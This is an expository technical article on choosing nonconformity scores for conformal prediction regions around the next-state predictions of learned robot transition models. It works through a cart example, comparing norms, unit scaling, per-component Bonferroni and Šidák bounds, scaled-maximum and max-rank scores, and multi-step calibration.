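# Nonconformity scores for multivariate state predictions of learned transition models

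## How a predicted next state becomes a prediction region

A transition model is a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers fit such models, often neural networks, to recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. The state of a cart on a straight track consists of its position and velocity, while the state of a drone or a legged robot has more components. The prediction is almost never exactly right. Suppose the model predicts a position of 1.00 m and a velocity of 0.50 m/s for the cart, and the sensors then show 1.03 m and 0.62 m/s. The difference, 0.03 m and 0.12 m/s, is the residual, a vector with one entry for each component of the state.

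The size of the residual matters most where a safety mechanism relies on the prediction. One such mechanism is a shield, which blocks actions whose predicted outcome may violate a safety requirement. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built one for simulated robots in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. A policy proposes several actions, a transition model predicts the state each would lead to, and the shield blocks those whose predicted state is within a certain distance of the unsafe set. This distance, the margin, allows for prediction error. It has to be large enough to keep the robot from harm, but not so large that the shield blocks nearly every action.

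Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to construct a prediction region, a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It assumes nothing about the form of the error distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The method ranks errors from small to large, which is easy for single numbers, but vectors have no obvious order. For example, it is unclear whether a residual of 0.03 m and 0.12 m/s is worse than one of 0.01 m and 0.30 m/s. Ranking such errors requires first defining a nonconformity score (the score, for short), a single number that measures how badly an observed next state fits the prediction.

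### From calibration scores to a threshold

Most work in robotics uses split conformal prediction, which fits the model on one set of data and measures its errors on another. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure for predictions of any kind. The steps for a transition model are as follows.

1. Fit the transition model on one part of the recorded transitions, and fix the formula for the score.
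2. Take n further transitions, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and pick the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold, q. The miscoverage level α is the permitted probability that the true next state falls outside the region.
4. For a new state and action, let the prediction region be the set of all next states whose score is at most q.

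With 99 calibration transitions and α = 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score and nine scores lie above it. A finite threshold at this α requires at least nine transitions. With n = 8, the rank is nine but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is set to infinity by convention and the region becomes the whole state space.

The procedure keeps coverage, the probability that the region contains the true next state, at 1 − α or higher. The proof's only condition is exchangeability, which means that the n calibration transitions and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but independence is not required. The argument is simplest when the n calibration scores and the new transition's score are all different. The new score then has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of holding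 each rank from smallest to largest, because every order is equally likely.

The new score is at or below q, the k-th smallest old score, exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or less. This is because a new score below q has at most k − 1 old scores smaller than it, while one above q has at least k. The probability of a rank of k or less is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, it is exactly 90 in 100. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

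Angelopoulos and colleagues show by the same calculation that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) when no scores are tied, so it is only slightly above the target. The region may still be very large if the model is poor, even for 90% coverage.

The argument does not assume that the model is accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that, once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on the correctness of the model.

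The probability averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the new transition. Any one calibration set yields a threshold that is slightly too high or slightly too low. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) show that with 1,000 calibration points and α = 10%, the coverage from a given calibration set typically lies between 88% and 92%. They consider 1,000 points enough for most purposes.

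### The cart, with numbers

One cart will serve as the example from here on. Its state is position and velocity. The residual of its transition model follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a standard deviation of 0.02 m in position and 0.20 m/s in velocity, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. As a covariance matrix this is

| | position | velocity |
|---|---|---|
| **position** | 0.0004 m² | 0.0032 m²/s |
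| **velocity** | 0.0032 m²/s | 0.04 m²/s² |

The miscoverage level is 10%. The calibration set is so large that the threshold equals the 90% quantile of the score's true distribution. This removes the sampling noise just described and leaves only the effect of the score.

The velocity errors are numerically ten times the position errors, but this ratio has no physical meaning because the units differ. The errors are also correlated. When the cart ends up 0.02 m further along than predicted, it is on average also moving 0.16 m/s faster than predicted. An unmodelled push would produce this pattern, since it carries the cart further and leaves it moving faster.

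### What the choice of score decides

The rank argument holds for nearly any score fixed in advance, even an uninformative one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise. The region then has valid coverage but is useless, because it is a random sample of all possible outcomes, just large enough to contain the true one with the required probability.

A score can also use only the cart's position error and ignore velocity. The 90% quantile of the absolute position error is 1.645 × 0.02 m, or about 0.033 m, so the region contains all states within 0.033 m of the predicted position, at any velocity. On a plot of position against velocity, this region is an infinitely long strip. It contains the true next state 90% of the time. The strip may be adequate for a shield that keeps the cart away from a wall, but it is useless for one that enforces a speed limit, because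 every strip contains forbidden speeds and the shield would have to block every action.

So validity does not distinguish a good score from a bad one, but the score determines the region's shape, its size, and which errors make it larger. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) give two familiar cases for robot dynamics. The Euclidean length of the residual produces a ball, and the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the predicted covariance into account, produces an ellipsoid. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score the single most important decision in implementing conformal prediction. For a vector-valued prediction that seems right, since there are far more ways to reduce a vector to one number than to measure the size of a scalar error.

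### Why the score needs data of its own

Fixing the score in advance means that no part of it, including the transition model, can depend on the calibration set. Otherwise, the score would not treat all n + 1 interchangeable transitions alike, as the rank argument requires.

If the model has memorised the calibration transitions, its residuals on them are all zero. When the score is a norm of the residual, the threshold is then also zero, and the region shrinks to the predicted point, which the next state will almost never equal. The new transition is the only one of the n + 1 that the model has not seen, so its score is bound to be the largest.

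Milder forms of the same mistake are easier to make. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a user who picks whichever of two models has the lower squared error on the calibration set, then computes the threshold from the same set. The guarantee no longer holds, even though neither model was fitted to the calibration data. A designer who tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest region also loses the guarantee. With a few candidates and thousands of transitions, the loss of coverage will usually be slight, but the theorem no longer limits it.

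Scores for state predictions often contain fitted components, such as a covariance matrix or an estimate of where the model is unreliable, and these need their own data. The 2026 method of Marques and Berenson includes local calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each part of the state-action space. The method also learns how to divide the space, so they split their recorded transitions once more, using some to learn the division and the rest to set the thresholds.

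The calibration transitions and the new one only need to be exchangeable given the data used for fitting, which is a little weaker than full independence of the two datasets. This condition holds, for example, when all the transitions together are exchangeable and the engineer splits them without looking at their contents.

Splitting the data leaves less for fitting the model and less for calibration. Full conformal prediction, an older version, uses all the data for both, but it must refit the model for every candidate outcome. This is infeasible for a neural network that a shield queries at each step.

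### One threshold before the action and after it

Before the cart acts, the shield uses the threshold to form a region around the predicted next state, and it allows the proposed action only if the whole region is safe. If the region contains the true next state with probability 90%, the next state is safe with probability at least 90%. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives the general result that any condition the decision-maker enforces over the whole region holds for the true state with at least the region's coverage probability.

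With a wall at 2.00 m and the position-only score, the shield accepts an action only if the predicted position is below about 1.967 m. This is more cautious than the 10% miss rate suggests. For an action exactly at the limit, the cart reaches the wall in only 5% of cases, because half of the misses fall short of the prediction, away from the wall. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, Marques and Berenson (2024) likewise note that in robot planning, states outside the region are not necessarily unsafe, so requiring the whole region to be safe is stricter than the safety requirement itself.

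The guarantee so far covers a single step. If each step has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss grows quickly over a run of many steps. Two standard methods address this. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), which predicts the paths of pedestrians around a robot, divides the permitted failure probability by the number of steps and computes each threshold at that stricter level. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) scores a whole trajectory by its largest model error, so that one threshold holds for the entire run.

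After the cart has acted and the next state is known, the same threshold can be used to test the transition. The monitor computes the score of the observed transition and raises an alarm if it exceeds q. Angelopoulos and Bates present this as outlier detection, with a false-alarm probability of at most α as long as new data come from the same source as the calibration data. The prediction region is exactly the set of next states that would not raise an alarm.

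The p-value for this test is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is the number of them that are at least as large as the new score. If four of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, the p-value is 5/100, which is below 10%, so the alarm goes off.

The shield and the monitor may need different miscoverage levels. At ten transitions a second, α = 10% means one false alarm a second on average. A smaller α reduces false alarms, but it also enlarges the region, so the shield permits fewer actions. A designer can take two ranks from the same sorted list, one for each purpose.

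The calibration does not control the chance of missing a mismatch, which is a difference between the real dynamics and those on which the model was trained or calibrated. If a mismatch changes the cart's velocity but not its next position, the position-only score will trigger no more alarms than before.

### Average coverage and exchangeable transitions

The guarantee holds on average over transitions, so coverage at a particular state and action can be far below 90%. It also requires the calibration transitions and the new one to be exchangeable. Feedback control can break this exchangeability because the controller's actions influence which states come next.

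Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the averaging with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Regions that always contain the true outcome for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage overall. Similarly, a vehicle's regions could contain the true next state on every dry stretch of road and miss it on every icy one, where the shield is most needed. Conditional coverage is a stronger property that requires 90% coverage at every state and action. Without further assumptions, no method can achieve it from finitely many transitions unless it returns a region that contains every possible next state. Local calibration is a compromise that guarantees average coverage within each part of the state-action space.

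Exchangeability only requires the calibration set to match the conditions of use. The transition model can be trained on data from a simulator or a different road surface, and its errors can be large. In their icy-road example, Marques and Berenson say that some of the calibration data must come from ice, even if the model's training data did not.

Feedback is harder to handle because a shield changes which actions the cart takes, and so which states it visits. Recordings made without the shield may therefore come from different states. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes a milder case, in which the controller changes how often each state occurs but not the distribution of errors at a given state. If the change in frequency is known, reweighting the calibration scores restores the guarantee.

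The difficulty grows when the controller keeps learning, because each new policy depends on past data and also shapes future data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that reweighting alone does not explicitly account for this dependence. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead bounds the worst shift that a policy update can cause, so that the safety guarantee carries over from one policy to the next.

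The cart has neither problem. Its residual has the same distribution at every state and action, regardless of what happened before, so no controller can steer the cart to states where the model predicts less accurately. If a score depends only on the residual, a region with 90% coverage on average also has 90% coverage at every state and action. Any difference between two such scores on the cart therefore comes from the scores themselves.

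## Measuring the whole error with one norm

The most direct way to turn a residual into one number is to measure its length. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, describe the norm of the residual as a standard score for vector-valued predictions. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It belongs to a family, the p-norms. For a residual with d entries r₁, …, r_d, the score is

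s = (|r₁|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the score is the sum of the absolute errors, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean norm of the error. As p grows, the largest entry has more influence, and in the limit the score is the largest absolute error, known as the maximum norm.

In two dimensions the prediction region is a diamond for p = 1, a disc for p = 2 and a square for the maximum norm. Values of p above 2 give squares with rounded corners. In three dimensions the corresponding shapes are an octahedron, a ball and a cube. Braun and colleagues give the volume for a threshold q of 1, and multiplying it by q^d gives the general formula

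V = (2q)^d · Γ(1 + 1/p)^d / Γ(1 + d/p),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The cube has volume (2q)^d and the ball π^(d/2) q^d / Γ(1 + d/2). In two dimensions the areas are 4q² for the square, πq² for the disc and 2q² for the diamond.

These formulas do not settle which norm gives the smallest region, because each norm has its own threshold. For independent Gaussian errors of equal spread, the ball is the best possible shape. A cube with the same 90% coverage is about 5% larger in two dimensions and about eight times larger in twelve. Other error distributions favour other shapes. Braun and colleagues fit p to the data along with the region's centre and scaling, and they obtained p = 1.98 for a Gaussian sample and p = 0.94 for an exponential one. (Below p = 1 the formula is no longer a true norm, and the sides of the region curve inwards.)

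### Why planners use the Euclidean norm

A single norm gives the planner a single threshold, which fits directly into a common kind of safety argument. Lindemann and colleagues express safety as the requirement that a function c of the robot's and a pedestrian's positions be nonnegative. For collision avoidance, c is the distance between the two minus a safety distance. If the pedestrian stands one metre from the predicted position, c differs from its predicted value by at most one metre. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance its argument moves, and here L = 1.

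If the pedestrian is within q of the prediction, the true c is at least the predicted c minus L·q. The planner therefore requires the predicted c to be at least L·q, regardless of the direction of the prediction error. With several pedestrians, the score is the largest of their Euclidean errors, so one threshold covers them all.

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated paths of three pedestrians, using 2,000 calibration trajectories and a permitted failure probability of 5% over 20 steps. Dividing that probability equally gives 0.25% per step, so each threshold is the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 scores. The regions contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%). Coverage somewhat above 95% is expected because the division allows for the worst case, in which no trajectory has misses at more than one step. A pedestrian who strays from the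 prediction at one step will often still be off it at the next. Replanning at every step with fresh predictions made the robot less cautious and reduced the average cost of its paths from 414 to 367.1.

In a second test, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs, where the theorem allows about five. The planner departed from the theorem in several ways, which weakens this check. It used thresholds computed for 30 steps although a run had 60, it took the smallest threshold found for each look-ahead time, and slack variables let it relax the constraint where the car's motion model did not match the simulator. The Euclidean score is still in use. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) applies it to agents that interact with the robot, taking the largest error over all agents and time steps.

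Wei and colleagues need a single number for a different reason. Their controller rests on contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories converge towards one another. If the model is exact, the distance D between the actual and the planned trajectory shrinks at a rate λ. Model error pushes the two apart, and the distance then obeys

dD/dt ≤ −λD + √m̄ · ‖R‖.

Here R is the part of the model error that the controller has not cancelled, expressed as a rate of change of the state. The constant m̄ bounds how much the method's distance measure stretches squared Euclidean lengths. When the score, the largest ‖R‖ during the run, is at most q, the two terms balance at D = √m̄ · q/λ. A run that starts within this distance of the plan therefore stays within it, with probability at least 1 − α. This gives a tube around the planned trajectory, and the planner keeps the whole tube inside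 the permitted states.

For a simulated system with three state components, Wei and colleagues trained the error predictor on 1,260 trajectories and calibrated on 540. At α = 5%, the tube contained 96.7% of 245 test trajectories. For a planar aircraft with six state components, it contained all ten test trajectories. Ten runs are weak evidence, since a tube with a true coverage of 80% would contain all ten about one time in nine. Ignoring direction also makes the bound looser, because the factor √m̄ treats every error as if it pointed in the direction that the distance measure stretches most.

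### The cart in metres and in centimetres

Both entries of a pedestrian's position error are in metres, so adding their squares makes sense. But the cart's residual mixes metres with metres per second. The 90% quantile of its Euclidean score is about 0.3302, so the region is a disc of that radius, with area π × 0.3302² ≈ 0.343 m·m/s.

The disc allows a position error of up to 0.33 m, which is more than 16 standard deviations and too loose to be useful near a wall. Its velocity bound of 0.330 m/s is almost the same as the 90% quantile of the velocity error alone, 0.329 m/s, so the score effectively measures only the velocity error. Choosing another p changes the area of the region, to about 0.25 m·m/s for p = 1 and 0.43 m·m/s for the maximum norm, but the position bound is still about a third of a metre in both cases.

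Now suppose the engineer records position in centimetres and leaves velocity in metres per second. The position error then has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and its numerical value is ten times the 0.20 of the velocity error, so position dominates the score. The threshold becomes 3.302, which allows an error of up to about 3.3 cm in position or 3.3 m/s in velocity. If the engineer uses decimetres instead, both standard deviations are 0.2 and neither component dominates.

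| Unit of position | Position bound | Velocity bound | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| metre | 0.330 m | 0.330 m/s | 0.343 m·m/s |
| decimetre | 0.045 m | 0.451 m/s | 0.064 m·m/s |
| centimetre | 0.033 m | 3.30 m/s | 0.343 m·m/s |

The regions for metres and centimetres happen to have equal areas because of the cart's particular numbers. In metres the velocity error is ten times the position error, and in centimetres the position error is ten times the velocity error. Judged by area alone, the two regions are equally good, but the metre region is useless near a wall and the centimetre region is useless for enforcing a speed limit.

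The unit of position also changes which errors count as worse. With position in metres, a residual of 0.03 m and 0.12 m/s scores 0.12 and a residual of 0.01 m and 0.30 m/s scores 0.30, so the second is worse. With position in centimetres and velocity still in m/s, the scores are 3.00 and 1.04, so the first is worse. A monitor with the same data and the same α would therefore raise alarms on different transitions depending on the unit.

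With an unscaled norm, the choice of units is therefore a modelling decision. If position is in metres and velocity in metres per second, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s counts as much as a position error of 0.1 m, which is how far the cart would drift in one second at that speed. If only position is changed to centimetres, the same velocity error counts as much as the drift in a hundredth of a second. Converting both, to centimetres and centimetres per second, multiplies all scores by 100 and leaves the region unchanged, but the relative weight of position and velocity still depends on using the second as the unit of time.

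The same imbalance can arise among quantities in standard units. The aircraft simulated by Wei and colleagues is light and turns easily, so an error of 0.1 N in the thrust of one propeller changes its vertical acceleration by about 0.2 m/s² and its angular acceleration by about 6.5 rad/s². The vertical error then has almost no effect on a plain norm of the two. Learned coordinates have no physical units. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) bases its scores on the norm of the model error in a latent space, where the size of each coordinate depends on how the encoder was trained.

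The effect of mixing units depends on which state components the model mispredicts. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the Euclidean norm to whole states, takes the largest deviation along a trajectory, and shrinks the free space and the goal by the resulting threshold. Its obstacles and goals lie in a plane, so only position decides whether a run succeeds. The norm does no harm in the first example, a car that moves more slowly than its model predicts, because the model predicts the heading exactly and only position errors remain. The second example is a planar quadrotor with a learned model, whose state also includes pitch, two velocities and an angular rate. Errors in these components raise the threshold, which enlarges the obstacles.

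It is hard to tell from the results how much this hurts performance. With a prescribed probability of 30%, the quadrotor completed about 80% of the tasks for which the planner found a plan, and with 90% it completed all of them. A planner without a margin completed about 55%. Completion far above the prescribed level suggests that the margin is cautious. The mixed norm is only one possible cause, because a quadrotor can also leave the ball without hitting anything, and the score takes the worst of ten control sequences for each calibration problem. The planner still found plans for most problems.

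### Fixed weights

The usual remedy is to divide each entry of the residual by a fixed scale before taking the norm. The disc or ball then becomes an ellipse or ellipsoid aligned with the axes, and its volume is multiplied by the product of the scales. With the maximum norm, the same division gives a box with a separate bound for each component. Only the ratios between the scales affect the region, because doubling every scale halves both the scores and the threshold.

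The scales can come from data, such as the standard deviation of each component's residual. Changing a component's unit then does not affect the score. For the cart, this gives the region in the decimetre row of the table, which has less than a fifth of the original disc's area. However, the velocity bound rises from 0.33 to 0.45 m/s.

Scales estimated from data assume that the typical errors in different components will keep the same proportions when the model is used. They also weight an error by how unusual it is, regardless of how dangerous it is. Estimating them from residuals on the model's own training data is risky, because a network may have memorised one component more closely than another. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (Principato, Stoltz and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate estimation set to learn a matrix A, and scores a residual r by √(rᵀAr). If A is diagonal,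 this is a norm with fixed weights. The paper's typical choice for A is the inverse of the residuals' covariance matrix, which gives the Mahalanobis distance.

Physical weights are based on the consequences of an error. If the cart's controller can correct its course after 0.1 s, a velocity error of 0.20 m/s causes a drift of 0.02 m, so the engineer can multiply velocity errors by 0.1 s and add them to position errors in metres. The engineer can also convert an angle error to metres by multiplying it by the distance from the robot's centre to its furthest corner. Such weights need no data and do not change when the model is retrained, but they assume that the chosen time or length is the one that matters for the task. For the cart, 0.1 s happens to give the same region as the standard deviations, but 1 s would give the original disc.

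The engineer can also leave components out of the score. In the quadrotor example, a score based on position alone would still guarantee that the robot avoids the obstacles, and its threshold could not be larger, because the position error is never longer than the whole error. The guarantee holds because Natraj and colleagues score entire trajectories, so the score already includes any effect of a velocity error on later positions. Leaving out velocity is less safe with a one-step score, because if the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model, an unbounded velocity error at one step becomes an unbounded position error at the next.

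### Headings and rotations

Weights do not help when subtraction gives the wrong error. Suppose the model predicts a heading of 179° and the robot ends up at −179°. Subtraction gives 358°, although the two directions are only 2° apart. A few such transitions have little effect on the threshold, because it is an order statistic, but each would set off a false alarm in a monitor. If their share of the calibration set exceeds α, the threshold rises to match their scores and the region includes every heading. For a single angle, adding or subtracting 360° until the difference lies between −180° and 180° corrects the error.

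Orientation in three dimensions needs more care, since different triples of roll, pitch and yaw can describe the same orientation. The natural error is the angle of the single rotation that carries the predicted orientation to the true one. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (Pathak and Seifi, 2026) uses this angle for cameras worn on the head. The score is the square root of a weighted sum of the squared rotation angle and the squared position error, with weights W_R and W_T respectively.

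For two image-based predictors, the hardest 25% of frames by rotation angle and the hardest 25% by a Euclidean score overlapped by only about a quarter. The frames picked out by rotation angle also had faster camera motion, with a mean displacement of 1.69 against 0.57 for one participant and 3.70 against 2.32 for another. For a constant-velocity predictor, however, the choice of score made almost no difference to coverage on the hardest frames.

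The geometry of rotations, to which Pathak and Seifi attribute the disagreement, can explain only part of it. The Euclidean distance between two rotation matrices is 2√2 · sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the orientations. This distance increases with θ up to 180°, so it ranks rotation errors in the same order as the angle. If their Euclidean score compares matrices in this way, the rankings can differ only because the two scores weight rotation against position differently. Correct geometry gives the size of a rotation error in radians, but W_R and W_T still determine how many metres of position error are equivalent to one radian of rotation error.

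A robot's motion also links its position and heading errors. A wheeled robot that sets off in a slightly wrong direction ends up to one side of its predicted position, and the sideways error grows with the distance driven. In *Lies We Can Trust*, Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025) criticise earlier conformal methods for treating position and heading as an ordinary vector. Their score compares position and heading as a single planar motion, and the resulting regions can be curved. In tests on a simulated and a real wheeled robot, these regions were smaller than those of the Euclidean baselines.

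## A separate bound for each state component

A norm combines the components of the residual before calibration, so the unit of one component affects the bounds on all the others. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating each component separately. The score for component j is its absolute error |r_j|, and the prediction region is a box that allows an error of at most q_j in each component j. The cart's position then has a bound in metres, and its velocity has a bound in metres per second. Measuring position in centimetres changes the numerical value of its bound, but the box still contains the same physical states.

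Each bound has to be stricter than a single score would require. If the cart's position and velocity errors each stayed within their bounds 90% of the time, the box could miss the next state in up to 20% of transitions, because the two components might exceed their bounds on different occasions. The Bonferroni correction therefore gives each of the d components an equal share, α/d, of the permitted miscoverage. The threshold q_j is the calibration error of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/d)⌉ in component j, so a new error exceeds it with probability at most α/d. The next state falls outside the box when at least one component exceeds its bound. By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

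P(|r_j| > q_j for some j) ≤ d · α/d = α.

The argument makes no assumption about how the errors in different components are related.

For the cart, each component is allowed 5% miscoverage. The 95% quantile of a Gaussian error's absolute value is 1.960 standard deviations, so the box allows errors of up to 0.039 m in position and 0.392 m/s in velocity. Its area is about 0.0615 m·m/s, slightly less than the 0.064 m·m/s of the Euclidean region scaled by the standard deviations.

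The shares can differ as long as they add up to α and the engineer fixes them before looking at the calibration set. For a cart that runs close to a wall but far below the speed limit, shares of 9% for position and 1% for velocity would tighten the position bound to 0.034 m and loosen the velocity bound to 0.515 m/s. In *Copula-based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021) use the same level for every component and regard the choice of different levels as an open question.

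### When large errors coincide

The union bound counts a transition twice if both components exceed their bounds. For the cart, this happens in about 2.2% of transitions, so the box misses the next state in 7.8% of transitions rather than 10%, and its coverage is 92.2%.

The correction is more conservative when large errors coincide more often. Suppose a model of a walking robot mispredicts each knee only when the foot on that side strikes the ground. The feet land at different times, so the misses never coincide and the union bound is exact. The bound is also nearly exact for independent errors. With α = 5% and 17 components, the number in the standard observation of the simulated HalfCheetah robot, independent errors give a coverage of 95.1%. Adding more components hardly changes this figure, because under independence the miss probability is at least 1 − e^(−α), or 4.88%.

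If all 17 components miss together, however, the box misses only as often as a single component does, or 0.29% of the time. For perfectly correlated Gaussian errors, a multiplier of 1.960 would give 95% coverage, but Bonferroni uses 2.974. This makes each side of the box 52% too long and the volume about 1,200 times what is needed.

The errors of real transition models probably fall between independence and this extreme. One reason is that errors in different components can be correlated, as with the cart. Some states are also harder to predict than others. For example, a patch of ice can enlarge the errors in many components at once, even if their signs are unrelated.

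The Šidák correction is exact when the component errors are independent. In that case, if each component stays within its bound with probability 1 − ε, all d do so with probability (1 − ε)^d. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives ε = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/d). For the cart, ε is 5.13% and the multiplier falls from 1.960 to 1.949.

This correction is not distribution-free. If the misses never coincide, the box misses with probability dε, which is 10.26% for two components and approaches 10.54% as their number grows. This cannot happen for the cart, because its errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that for such errors the product formula is a lower bound on coverage at any correlation. But the engineer cannot verify that a neural network's errors are Gaussian, and the gain is too small to justify the assumption.

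The Šidák level can still be far too cautious. Messoudi and colleagues tested it on eight regression data sets with two to 16 targets. On the two data sets with 16 targets, coverage exceeded the requested level by 14 and 17 percentage points, averaged over a range of confidence levels. The excess reached 25 points on a data set with only four targets, which are nearly identical because they are repeated measurements of one computation's running time. The Bonferroni level is stricter, so its boxes would have had slightly higher coverage. Messoudi and colleagues reduce the excess by estimating the dependence between errors with a copula, a function that describes this dependence separately from the size of each error.

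### The calibration cost

A smaller miscoverage level per component also requires more data. As with a single score, the rank must not exceed n if the threshold is to be finite. Here this means that (n + 1) · α/d must be at least 1, so

n ≥ d/α − 1.

| Components | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 2 | 19 | 39 | 199 |
| 17 | 169 | 339 | 1,699 |

These are the smallest calibration sets that give any bound. With 339 transitions for 17 components, each bound equals the largest error in its component, so a single faulty sensor reading can determine it. With 1,000 transitions, each bound is the second-largest error. These extreme order statistics vary widely from one calibration set to the next, especially if large errors are rare but severe.

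### One threshold for the scaled maximum

The engineer can keep the box and avoid the union bound by using the maximum norm with fixed weights, here called the scaled maximum:

s = max(|r₁|/σ₁, …, |r_d|/σ_d).

Here σ_j is the scale for component j, and the box has half-widths qσ₁, …, qσ_d. Each transition yields one score, and a single threshold q at the full level α covers all components jointly. The calibration scores reflect how often large errors occur together in different components. At α = 5%, 19 calibration transitions are enough for a finite threshold, regardless of the number of components.

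With the standard deviations as scales, the cart's threshold is about 1.846. The box allows errors of up to 0.037 m and 0.369 m/s. Its area is about 0.0545, 11% smaller than that of the Bonferroni box, and its coverage is exactly 90%. The threshold would be 1.949 if the two errors were independent and 1.645 if they were perfectly correlated.

When all components share one threshold, errors in one component can loosen the bounds on all the others. Suppose jolts occur in 12% of the cart's transitions and cause velocity errors spread evenly between 2 and 3 m/s, while position errors stay the same. With the old scales, these transitions score at least 10. Since they make up more than 10% of the total, the threshold rises above 10 and the position bound rises above 0.20 m. In the Bonferroni box, the position bound stays at 0.039 m and only the velocity bound grows.

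Better scales remove most of this effect. If the engineer recomputes the standard deviations with the jolts included, the velocity scale rises to about 0.9 m/s and the position bound falls to about 0.05 m. If each component's scale is instead the 95% quantile of its absolute error, the position bound returns to 0.039 m. Quantiles work better here because the box depends on how the errors compare near the bound, while a standard deviation describes the whole distribution. Scales equal to the 1 − α/d quantiles give the box the same proportions as the Bonferroni box, and the shared threshold then sets its size to give the right coverage. Like any fitted part of a score, the scales need separate data, but a poor estimate distorts only the proportions of the box.

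A component with almost no error causes a different problem. In some simulators, the next position follows from the current position and velocity by a simple formula, which a model can learn almost perfectly. If the estimated scale is a thousandth of a millimetre, an error of one millimetre scores 1,000. If such errors occur in more than a share α of transitions, they alone determine the threshold, and every other bound becomes too wide to be useful. A lower limit on the scale, such as the resolution of the sensor, prevents this. Messoudi and colleagues standardise all targets, use a second network to predict the scales for each input, and add 0.1 to each predicted scale.

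*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing scales by replacing errors with ranks. The method ranks the calibration errors within each component, takes the largest rank for each transition, and finds the usual order statistic of these maxima. If this rank is 950, each component's bound is the 950th smallest calibration error for that component. The rank does not depend on units or on the shape of the tails, and it adapts to components whose errors are large in the same transitions.

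Max-rank computes its ranks from the calibration set itself, so the exact argument for a score fixed in advance does not apply, although Timans and colleagues state that the method needs no assumptions beyond those of conformal prediction. This matters when there are few transitions. With 50 independent components, 99 transitions and α = 10%, about 40 of the transitions will have the largest error in at least one component. The 90th smallest maximum is therefore almost certain to be rank 99, which makes each bound the largest calibration error. A new transition stays within one such bound with probability 99/100, and within all 50 with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. Bonferroni would need at least 499 transitions to give finite bounds here. Computing the ranks relative to a separate data set would restore max-rank's guarantee.

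### Several steps ahead

A planner that looks T steps ahead predicts T states, and their residuals form a vector with d × T entries. The same methods apply to this vector, but the calibration set must consist of whole trajectories, because successive errors within a trajectory are generally not exchangeable. For 17 components and 20 steps, the Bonferroni correction requires 340 bounds and, at α = 5%, at least 6,799 trajectories.

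Planners can reduce this number by combining some of the errors before applying the union bound. The pedestrian planner of Lindemann and colleagues uses a score that already covers all pedestrians at a step, so it applies the union bound only over the steps. With three pedestrians and 20 steps, this requires at least 399 trajectories at 5%, while separate bounds for each pedestrian would require 1,199.

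A maximum over the steps as well would remove the union bound altogether. However, errors usually grow with the look-ahead time, so the last step would dominate an unweighted maximum, and the region for the first step would be as large as that for the last. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore give each step a weight:

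s = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T),

where e_t is the Euclidean error at step t. The region at step t is a ball of radius q/w_t. They choose the weights on a separate set of trajectories by minimising the 1 − α quantile of the score. The weights must add up to one, since otherwise setting them all to zero would be optimal.

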